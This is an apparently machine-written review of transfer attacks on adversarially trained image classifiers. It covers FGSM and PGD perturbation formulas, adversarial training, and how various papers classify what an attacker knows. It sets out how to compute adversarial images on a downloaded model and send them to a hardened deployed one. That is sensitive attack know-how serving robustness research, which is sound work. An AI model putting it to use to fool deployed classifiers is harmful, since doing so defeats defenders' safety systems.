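# Transfer attacks from a surrogate model against adversarially trained classifiers

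## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and surrogate models

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. An attacker can make most such classifiers return a wrong label by changing the picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The easiest way to find one is to compute it from the classifier's internal weights, but the company that runs the classifier may well keep those private. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model that they have full access to (the surrogate), then sends it to the classifier they want to fool (the target). This often succeeds against ordinary classifiers. Defenders can harden a classifier through adversarial training, in which they train it on adversarial examples until it learns to label them correctly. How well a transfer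 attack works against such a target depends a good deal on the surrogate. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write F(x) for the list of class probabilities that a neural network outputs for a picture x, and C(x) for the class with the highest probability. Suppose C(x) = l for an ordinary picture x. A picture x′ close to x is an untargeted adversarial example if C(x′) ≠ l, and a targeted one if C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. For example, an untargeted attack on a picture of a stop sign succeeds if the network classifies it as anything else, while a targeted attack might require the network to classify it as a yield sign. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security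 Domain* (2020), Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that untargeted examples transfer easily to other models, while targeted ones rarely keep their target label.

The attacker uses the loss L(θ, x, y) to tell whether a change to the picture helps. The loss measures how wrong the network with weights θ is on picture x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an untargeted attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it.

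The perturbation budget ε quantifies "close to x" as the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An 8-bit picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value of every pixel by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey pixel at (128, 128, 128) can end up anywhere between 120 and 136 in each colour. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs of ten kinds of object, are 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker can change 3,072 values in each.

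The usual ℓ2 budget on the same pictures is 0.5. Spread evenly, that is a little over 2 levels per value, much less than the 8 allowed under ℓ∞. An attacker could instead change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses both budgets for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers chose these values so that no change within the budget should alter the picture's true label. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting such small changes is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient.

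In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a change as small as 8 levels can be enough to fool a classifier. If the input has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

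### Computing an attack: one step or several

Their argument led directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry for each value in the image, and the entry's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. FGSM uses only the signs, moving every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, all in one step. A targeted version replaces y with the desired wrong label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for t. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images at ε = 0.25, with image values ranging from 0 to 1.

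One large step is crude, because the gradient at x describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls the result back inside the budget. For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a colour value that is 120 in the original picture can range from 112 to 128. At each step, the attacker runs the current picture through the network and computes the gradient of the loss. If earlier steps have brought the value to 127 and its gradient entry is positive, adding 2 gives 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the entry is negative, the value becomes 125. The attacker updates all the values in the picture this way at the same time, and clips any that would leave the range from 0 to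 255.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from a random point within the perturbation budget. In their experiments, runs from many starting points ended at different perturbations but very similar losses. They took this as a sign that PGD reaches about as high a loss as any gradient-based attack could. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, still uses their ε = 8/255 and step size of 2/255 as defaults, with 100 steps.

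### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's problem as a single formula:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the budget

E is the average over the data. The inner problem is the attack, in which the weights are fixed and the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss on a given picture. The outer problem is training, in which the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

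In practice, the two problems become nested loops. For each batch of training pictures, the inner loop runs an attack against the current network. The outer loop then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Each update changes the network, so the inner loop has to run again for the next batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps of size 2 within ε = 8, which takes about eight gradient computations per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

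Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify ignoring how the worst δ shifts as the weights change. The theorem implies that the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. Real networks violate its assumptions (they are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima), so the better argument is that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, even where ordinary training of the same network produced an accurate classifier.

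The defender can also use FGSM in the inner loop. This one-step adversarial training takes far less computation than the multi-step kind. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014, weighting the clean and FGSM losses equally. One-step and multi-step training produce quite different target classifiers.

Estimates of a classifier's robustness depend on the attack used, because a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Croce and colleagues explain that this cannot be computed exactly for networks of realistic size. Researchers therefore run attacks and report the share of images still labelled correctly, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy that a stronger attack can lower.

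Most robustness evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack runs them in sequence, each on the images that the previous attacks failed to get misclassified, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published models under the same perturbation budgets.

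On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, an ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard labels 94.78% of clean pictures correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The entry from Mądry and colleagues gets 87.14% and 44.04%. Robustness has since improved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on this leaderboard, of which the most robust reaches 93.6% on clean pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Bunzel also found that hardened models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

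### What the attacker can see

All those robust accuracies assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target's weights and uses them to compute gradients. In a query attack, such as Square Attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can send images to the target, observe its answers, and keep adjusting an image until the predicted label changes. A transfer attack requires neither the weights nor the answers. The attacker makes the adversarial image using only the surrogate, then sends it to the target.

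Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and were the first to observe that these examples transfer between networks. In one experiment, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered test images by the smallest amount that would fool a network trained on the first half. A network of the same design trained on the second half misclassified only 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by a bit more than half, to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. This suggests that an example that only just fools the surrogate is unlikely to transfer.

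*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes two ways to obtain a surrogate. The attacker can train a model on their own data and hope that it resembles the target closely enough, or send inputs to the target and train a model to imitate its outputs.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used surrogate models to attack classifiers whose internals they could not inspect. They present this as the first practical demonstration of its kind against a remote deep network. They asked the target to label a few example images, trained a surrogate on those labels, used the surrogate to generate new images near its decision boundaries, and repeated the process. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on the surrogate. Models on Amazon's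 and Google's services misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries. The researchers had created these target models themselves through the companies' automated services, so no working product was at risk. The method combines a query attack with a transfer attack, since it needs the target's labels to build the surrogate but not to compute the final examples.

### A published model and its hardened successor

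An attacker can get a surrogate more simply by downloading one. Suppose a company publishes a classifier F, including its weights, and later deploys a hardened version, F′, whose weights it keeps private. An attacker who downloaded F runs PGD on it and sends the resulting examples to F′. F is then both the original model and the surrogate, and F′ is the target. The attacker makes these examples without training a model or querying F′. If they also don't know that F′ exists, they are what Carlini and Wagner call a zero-knowledge adversary.

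If the company had deployed F unchanged, this would be a white-box attack. Because it deployed F′ instead, the attack's success depends on how many of the perturbations that fool F also fool F′, which may depend on how the company produced F′. It can fine-tune F, starting from the published weights and continuing with adversarial training. F′ then has the same architecture as F and may retain much of what F had learned. Or it can train a new model on the same data from random initial weights, possibly with a different architecture, in which case F and F′ share only the data and the task.

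Adversarial examples probably transfer more often when one model is fine-tuned from the other, but this is a guess, and results for separately trained models do not test it. Those results do show that undefended models need not share a training history for adversarial examples to transfer between them. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five neural networks on separate portions of MNIST, and for every pair, at least 49% of the adversarial examples computed on one network fooled the other. Mądry and colleagues also used a separately trained copy as the undefended surrogate when they attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

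Goodfellow and colleagues made an early measurement of the step from F to F′, again with separately trained networks on MNIST. The undefended network had misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples computed on itself. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of examples computed on the undefended network and 17.9% of those computed on its own weights. Surprisingly, the attack worked slightly better without the target's weights than with them. That can be a symptom of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide to misclassified inputs that still exist nearby, but a gap of 1.7 percentage points on one small dataset is weak evidence for it.

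## What the attacker knows: Carlini and Wagner's three adversaries

An attacker might compute adversarial examples on F and send them to F′ because they believe the company still runs F, or because they know about F′ but have no better surrogate. They could send the same pictures in both cases. But an attacker who knows about F′ can look for a better surrogate, so any estimate of how well F′ resists transfer attacks has to start from an assumption about what the attacker knows.

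Carlini and Wagner defined three assumptions about what an attacker knows in 2017, when they tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector D works alongside a classifier F and flags pictures that look adversarial, so that the system can reject them. The attacker needs a picture that F misclassifies and D fails to flag.

### The three adversaries and where they come from

The zero-knowledge adversary computes adversarial examples on the classifier F and doesn't know that the detector D exists. The perfect-knowledge adversary knows about D, has its parameters, and looks for images that fool both F and D. The limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

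The name "zero-knowledge" is misleading, because this attacker may know everything except that a defence exists. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) states that the zero-knowledge adversary has F's parameters. But *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses the term for an attacker who knows little about the classifier and learns about it through queries.

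Carlini and Wagner credit their three adversaries to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues first published in 2013 and posted online in 2017. That paper describes only two, one with perfect knowledge and one with limited knowledge. Biggio and colleagues wanted to get malicious PDF files past classifiers that counted certain keywords in a file's structure. Removing keywords can corrupt a PDF, so their attack only added them. The perfect-knowledge attacker had the trained classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knew which keywords the classifier counted and what type of classifier it was, but had to train a surrogate on other files.

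The limited-knowledge attacker needed only a small dataset to train an effective surrogate. The target classifiers were trained on 500 files, and the attacker trained a surrogate on 100 others, which were labeled by querying the target. Files modified to fool the surrogate evaded the target only slightly less often than files modified with perfect knowledge of the target. Biggio and colleagues got similar results when they trained the surrogate on the files' true labels, because the targets classified almost all the files correctly. That version is a transfer attack in the sense used here because the attacker makes no queries.

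None of these classifiers had a defence, so an attacker could not be unaware of one. The zero-knowledge adversary therefore seems to be Carlini and Wagner's own addition. They also changed the limited-knowledge adversary, who lacks the classifier itself in the PDF experiments. Carlini and Wagner usually give this attacker the classifier and withhold only the detector.

### The order of testing

Carlini and Wagner test a defence against the zero-knowledge adversary first, the perfect-knowledge adversary next, and the limited-knowledge adversary last, if at all.

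The zero-knowledge test should be easy to pass, since the attacker doesn't try to avoid the detector. A defence that fails it will also fail the other two tests, because a better-informed attacker can send the same images. Yet Carlini and Wagner found six of the ten detectors significantly less effective than believed, even in this test. One of them, by Li and Li, examines the activations inside F. On MNIST, its first stage flagged 62% of the adversarial images, but also 37% of the ordinary ones.

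The perfect-knowledge test takes more work because the attacker needs a loss function that reflects both the classifier's label and the detector's output. A poorly chosen loss can make a weak defence look strong. Feinman and colleagues' detector, for example, runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and flags a picture if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then attacked several randomized copies of the network at once, adding up the losses, and succeeded 98% of the time.

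The limited-knowledge test is informative only if the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded, because only then might keeping the defence's parameters secret make a difference. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeded, the limited-knowledge adversary could use it too. If the perfect-knowledge attack failed, Carlini and Wagner argue, an attacker with less information will also fail.

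This reasoning holds for attackers but can fail for particular attacks. A perfect-knowledge adversary can train a surrogate, so they are never worse off than a limited-knowledge one. But a gradient attack computed directly on the target can do worse than one computed on a surrogate. When the target is hard to optimize against, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) recommends using a surrogate with a smoother objective, even if the attacker has the target. A researcher whose white-box gradient attack fails should therefore try a transfer attack before concluding that the defence works.

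### A worked case: adversarial retraining on MNIST

Of the ten defences, the one in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) is closest to adversarial training. It gives all adversarial examples one new label, whereas adversarial training gives each its correct label. An MNIST network therefore has eleven classes instead of ten.

The defender first trains an ordinary network, which Carlini and Wagner call F_base, and computes an adversarial example against it from each training picture. The defender then adds these examples to the training set under the new label and trains a second network, F_secured, on the enlarged set. F_secured both classifies and detects, so the attacker can't separate the two tasks. It also replaces F_base entirely, just as F′ replaces F.

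The defence looked good in the original experiments. Accuracy on clean MNIST pictures fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of them. When Grosse and colleagues attacked the defended network directly, it flagged more than 99% of the FGSM examples and 83.76% of those from JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of pixels, chosen for their effect on the output. It gave another 16.22% of the JSMA examples a wrong digit label without flagging them.

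Carlini and Wagner considered both attacks too weak for a serious test and used their own, which searches for the closest picture to x that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class t:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the score for class i before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a 7 as a 3. If class 7 has the highest score, 9, and class 3 has a score of 4, then ℓ is 5, and the attack changes the picture to reduce ℓ. With κ = 0, ℓ stops falling once the score for class 3 equals the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 10, ℓ keeps falling until class 3 is 10 above that score, which gives a high-confidence adversarial example. The constant c sets the weight of ℓ relative to the size of the change, and the attacker finds a suitable value by binary search.

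Carlini and Wagner measured how much high confidence improves transfer on another detector, by Metzen and colleagues. On MNIST, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred from one copy of the detector to another, compared with 98% of high-confidence examples, which needed 28% more distortion.

The attack has no perturbation budget and searches for the smallest change that works, so Carlini and Wagner report both its success rate and the average ℓ2 distance between the original and altered pictures.

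For the zero-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner retrained Grosse's defence on examples from their own attack, then ran the attack on F_base using test images. F_secured flagged 98.5% of the results and correctly classified about half of the rest, so fewer than 1 in 100 succeeded. The test favoured the defender, who had trained F_secured on examples from the same attack against the same network. On CIFAR-10, which Grosse and colleagues never claimed to protect, the defence had to flag 40% of ordinary images to detect 70% of adversarial examples.

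The perfect-knowledge attack on F_secured needed no special loss function because it was targeted, and the network can't assign a picture to both the chosen digit and the adversarial class. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, with an average distortion of 2.26, about 10% more than the 2.05 for F_base.

The defence had stopped the zero-knowledge attack but not the perfect-knowledge one, so Carlini and Wagner tested a limited-knowledge attack. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network with Grosse's defence on each half. They then computed adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. Between two undefended networks trained on the same halves, it had the same success rate with a distortion of 5.1.

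Attacking without the target's weights required more than twice the distortion (5.3 compared with 2.26), but nearly all of that increase also appeared when neither the surrogate nor the target had a defence. Grosse's method added about 4%, so most of the extra protection came from keeping the weights private.

Grosse and colleagues had also tested transfer, with very different results. They trained two surrogates on the target's own training data, one without the extra class and one with it. The first is roughly what a zero-knowledge adversary would use, and the second is roughly what a limited-knowledge adversary would use. On MNIST, the target misclassified 2.7% of the JSMA examples made with the first surrogate and 6.7% of those made with the second. With FGSM, both rates were below 2%.

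The same comparison showed a much larger gap on DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps used to train malware detectors, where 0.8% of the JSMA examples transferred from the undefended surrogate and 35.8% from the defended one. When Grosse and colleagues attacked the defended DREBIN network directly, they found no gain in robustness, although the attack had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3. The attacker therefore did far better when it knew the type of defence, and better still when it also had the weights.

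The gap between 6.7% and 98% on MNIST is too large for the choice of training data to explain. The JSMA attack could change at most 80 of the 784 pixels and wasn't designed to produce high-confidence examples, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack could change the image as much as it needed to. In a footnote, Grosse and colleagues accept that optimization-based attacks defeat their method, but point out that these attacks take more computation.

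Carlini and Wagner's 98% success rate also doesn't measure how many pictures would be misclassified within a fixed budget. If the budget were an ℓ2 distance of 3, many of the transferred examples would presumably exceed it, while most of the perfect-knowledge ones might not. Researchers normally evaluate adversarial training against a fixed budget, so keeping the weights secret may protect a classifier more by that measure than the MNIST success rates suggest.

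### Applying the scheme to F and F′

Carlini and Wagner tested only detectors, so applying their scheme to adversarial training means extending it. When a defender adds a detector D, the original classifier F still produces the labels. The zero-knowledge adversary's picture already fools F, so the attack fails only if D flags it. Adversarial training replaces F with a new classifier, F′. A picture that fools F may still get its correct label from F′, and the attack then fails without being detected.

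A zero-knowledge adversary believes they are carrying out a white-box attack on F, and almost all of their examples succeed when they check them on F. They therefore have no reason to look for high-confidence examples or use any of the techniques designed to make examples transfer better. An experiment that combines such techniques with an undefended surrogate models an attacker who knows that the target isn't F but still uses an undefended surrogate. It may well overestimate what an unaware attacker would achieve.

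A limited-knowledge adversary knows that the company used adversarial training and how, perhaps including the number of attack steps and the budget. They can train their own robust model the same way and use it as the surrogate. If F is public, they can also start from its weights, which may bring the surrogate closer to F′ if the company also started from them. This takes more work than imitating a detector, because the attacker has to reproduce the whole classifier and run the full adversarial training themselves.

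This adversary may also know more than Carlini and Wagner assumed. They gave the attacker and the defender separate halves of the training set, but anyone can download CIFAR-10. Grosse and colleagues gave their attacker the defender's training data to simulate a worst case. Anyone reporting results for a limited-knowledge attack on F′ should therefore state whether the two models shared training data.

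The perfect-knowledge adversary has the weights of F′, so they need no surrogate and attack F′ directly, as AutoAttack does in the RobustBench evaluations.

| Attacker | What they hold | What they know about the hardening | Surrogate | Fit with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | All the weights of F | Nothing; they think F is the target | F | Good |
| Limited-knowledge | Suitable training data, and F if it is public | That the company used adversarial training, and how | Their own adversarially trained model | Good, but they may also have the defender's data |
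| Perfect-knowledge | All the weights of F′ | Everything | None; they attack F′ directly | Good |
| Aware, but without a robust model | All the weights of F | That F′ exists | F | Poor: same surrogate as zero-knowledge, different knowledge |
| Suspects a defence | F, and perhaps a public robust model | Only that there may have been some | F, the robust model, or both | Poor: the scheme has no place for uncertainty |
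| Uses an unrelated robust model | A robust model that someone else trained | Perhaps that F′ is hardened, but not how | That robust model | Poor: falls between zero and limited knowledge |

The same order of testing applies to F′, but an attack may now succeed on only some of the pictures. Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attack succeeded on every picture against Grosse's defence. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack changes the network's answer from right to wrong on only about 43 of every 100 pictures.

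Suppose that examples computed on an undefended surrogate fool this network on 5 of those 43 pictures. A limited-knowledge adversary can use the same examples, so they should be able to fool the network on at least 5. If AutoAttack is close to the strongest possible attack, the adversary can't fool it on many more than 43. The limited-knowledge test would then show where in that range an attacker with a better surrogate falls. The test would tell us little about a target on which the undefended surrogate already does about as well as AutoAttack.

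### Attackers who fit the scheme badly

An attacker who knows about F′ but lacks the resources to train a robust model will use F, just as a zero-knowledge adversary does. If both run the same attack with the same settings, they will get identical results. Knowing which surrogate a researcher used is therefore not enough to determine what an attacker would have believed. Definitions of a transfer attack, such as the one in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), often cover only the attacker's access to the two models, so they fit both zero-knowledge and limited-knowledge adversaries.

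Carlini and Wagner also assume that the attacker either knows about the defence or is unaware of it, but a real attacker may well suspect a defence without being sure. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) models this uncertainty as a game. The defender chooses whether to deploy a defended or an undefended classifier, and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended or an undefended surrogate. Neither sees the other's choice, so the attacker's best option depends on how likely they think the target is to be defended.

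An attacker in this position might be able to avoid choosing by adding the losses of F and a robust model and looking for one perturbation that fools both, much as Carlini and Wagner did with randomized copies of a single network. But the perturbation would have to fool both models within the same budget, so it might be less effective against either type of target than one computed for that type alone.

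An unrelated robust model is probably the easiest hardened surrogate to get, because RobustBench offers dozens for download. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended models for each dataset by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and used the least robust, the median and the most robust as surrogates. For CIFAR-10, they tested these against 66 other defended models and 12 undefended ones. They note that earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates, the kind a zero-knowledge adversary would have.

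An attacker who downloads one of these robust models may know nothing about how the company trained F′. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge adversary knows how the defender trained the defence, so an attacker without that knowledge doesn't qualify. Yet the downloaded surrogate may resemble F′ more closely than F does, because the surrogate and F′ have both been through some form of adversarial training. Only experiments with mismatched robust models can show how much the attacker loses by not knowing the details.

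## How other classifications name the same attack

Other researchers describe the zero-knowledge adversary, who has F but doesn't know about F′, as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Results for a "black-box attack" in two papers may therefore come from attackers who knew very different things.

### One attacker, several labels

Some of these researchers started from Carlini and Wagner's three adversaries but named the attacks differently. In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) propose a detector that examines how training pictures influence the network's answer. They call the zero-knowledge adversary's attacks grey-box, the perfect-knowledge adversary's white-box, and the limited-knowledge adversary's black-box. Their limited-knowledge adversary knows which defence the network has but lacks the network's parameters and training data, so the black-box attacker knows more about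 the defence than the grey-box attacker but less about the network.

Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, call the zero-knowledge adversary black-box, and add in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner used no such category. Their defence adds a second network and flags an image when the two networks disagree about its label. In one version, the second network learns from images cut into blocks and shuffled. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the original network, so only the second network is a black box.

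Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, call the same attacker white-box. They use the term for anyone who has the classifier's internals, and divide these attackers into static ones, who don't know that a detector exists, and adaptive ones, who know about the detector and its parameters.

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) keep the name "zero-knowledge" and specify that this attacker knows the exact architecture and parameters of the undefended model. Their defence combines the outputs of many classifiers, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way. Their black-box attacker knows there is a defence but has no access to these classifiers. In one test, this attacker sends the defended system between 1,000 and 5,000 pictures and trains a surrogate on its answers. Alam and colleagues' black-box attacker does not send pictures to the system it attacks or train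 a surrogate on that system's answers.

A single paper can also use two labels for the same attacker. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to remove adversarial perturbations by altering each picture before classifying it. One of their methods, quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary ImageNet network, quilted them, and gave them to the same network, which labelled 30–40% correctly. They called this a grey-box attack because the attacker had the network's architecture and parameters but did not know about the defence.

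Guo and colleagues then trained a new network on quilted pictures and tested it on the same adversarial examples, but now called the attack black-box. In a closely related test, the retrained network classified about 65% of the examples correctly. The attacker's knowledge was the same as in the previous experiment. The name changed because the defender had replaced the network that the attacker held. By that usage, an attack computed on F and sent to F′ is black-box, since adversarial training replaces the weights of F.

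| Source | Label for the unaware attacker | Definition in brief | Other attackers in the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaliwal and Shintre | Grey-box | Has the network's parameters; doesn't know there is a defence | White-box: knows everything. Black-box: knows only the type of defence |
| Alam and colleagues | Black-box | Attacks the unsecured network; doesn't know about the second one | White-box: knows both networks |
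| Eniser and colleagues | Static, a kind of white-box | Has the network's parameters; doesn't know there is a detector | Adaptive: knows the detector and its parameters |
| Meng and colleagues | Zero-knowledge | Has the undefended model; doesn't know there is a defence | Black-box: knows there is a defence but lacks the ensemble |
| Guo and colleagues | Grey-box, or black-box if the defender has retrained the network | Has the original network; doesn't know the defence strategy | Grey-box: has the retrained network but not the transformation |

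The last entry comes from a further experiment, in which Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the retrained network and withheld only the transformation. They used it to compare their defences with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed on other models. Under an iterated version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network labelled 5.07% of the pictures correctly, compared with 33.22% for quilting. But an adversarially trained network has no separate transformation to withhold, so its attacker had the entire defended system. This difference favoured the transformation defences, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell from the two figures which defence is stronger.

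### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defence

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, avoid some of this confusion by classifying the attacker twice. White-box, black-box and grey-box describe what the attacker knows about the classifier, while zero, limited and perfect knowledge describe what the attacker knows about the detector. An attacker who has the classifier but doesn't know about the detector is white-box on the first scale and zero-knowledge on the second. The meaning of grey-box still varies between papers. Aldahdooh and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows the training data but not the architecture, while Guo and colleagues' has both the architecture and the weights.

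The two scales work well for a detector because the original classifier stays in use. They are harder to apply to adversarial training, where F′ is both the classifier and the defence. An attacker who has F's weights is white-box if "the model" means F, but not if it means F′. Much of the disagreement about labels seems to come from this ambiguity, and specifying which model's weights the attacker has would remove it.

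### Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, describe attackers by listing the information they have. They treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, modelled on the games cryptographers use to define security. The defender has a classifier M and a test D that rejects inputs that look manipulated. In most experiments on images, D amounts to a limit on the size of the perturbation.

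The attacker gets information from what Fenaux and Kerschbaum call oracles. An oracle is a formal stand-in for a source of information. One might supply M's weights, while another returns M's label for any picture the attacker submits, up to a fixed number of queries. The game then runs as follows:

1. The defender trains M.
2. The attacker uses the oracles to make an altered picture x′ and checks it against D′, their own version of D. If D′ rejects x′, they try again.
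3. The attacker submits x′. If D rejects it, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise the defender classifies x′ with M, and the attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the chosen one.

A zero-knowledge adversary and a perfect-knowledge adversary can play this same game with different oracles. Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort the oracles by whether they give information about the model, the data, the training or the defence, and rank them within each of these four categories. Oracle A ranks above oracle B if an efficient algorithm can compute B's output from A's.

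An attacker who has M's weights can run M on any picture and read its score for each class, so weights rank above scores. Scores rank above labels because the label is the class with the highest score, and the label alone doesn't reveal the scores. An attacker can use M's scores to approximate M but can't always recover its exact weights, because infinitely many sets of weights may fit any finite number of scores.

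The oracles form a partial order, meaning that some can't be ranked against each other. Knowing that the target is a ResNet-18, a common network design, doesn't tell the attacker how it scores a particular picture, and the attacker can't identify the design with certainty from the scores. Similarly, in the data category, the defender's training data, other data from the same distribution, and unrelated data can't be computed from one another. An attacker who has two of these does rank above an attacker who has only one of those two.

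In the defence category, the highest oracle gives the attacker the type of defence and its parameters. The next gives the type but not the exact parameters, and the lowest gives only a set of possible defences. The first two roughly match perfect and limited knowledge. The third covers an attacker who only suspects that a defence is in use.

The attacker who holds F has no defence information, but can download the training data if F was a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their training information is partial, because they may know how the company trained F but not how it hardened F′. Their model information is harder to classify, because the oracles in the model category describe the target, F′. The weights of F reveal the architecture of F′ if the company kept the same design. If the company also fine-tuned F′ from F, the weights of F probably reveal much more, but the category has no oracle for the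 weights of an earlier version.

Another attacker might know that the company used adversarial training but have neither F nor the training data. This attacker knows less about the data than the first but more about the defence, so neither is better informed overall. The ordering ranks attackers only by what they know, so it takes an experiment to find out whether one of them fools F′ more often.

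Adversarial training fits awkwardly into Fenaux and Kerschbaum's categories, as their own example shows. They classify the attackers that Mądry and colleagues used, including one who computes adversarial examples on an undefended copy of the network. Mądry and colleagues call this a black-box attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's table lists this attacker as having the defender's original training procedure but no information about the defence. Yet the defence was adversarial training, so anyone who had the original procedure would know about it. The table also lists the attacker as having access to the target's scores, which a transfer attack doesn't need.

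The same paper surveys 83 papers on attacks, mostly from 2022 or later. None of the attacks used information about a defence, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum left that category out of their summary table. They also found that most of the transfer attacks whose results they compared relied on the defender's training procedure, usually to train surrogates, and that this assumption was left implicit in the papers.

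Access to training data may also matter a great deal. On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, a transfer attack that used the target's training data caused errors on 92.62% of images, compared with 47.19% for an attack that used only unrelated data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training data seems critical, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two attacks used different algorithms against different classifiers, and they treat the lower figure as unreliable.

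### The NIST taxonomy

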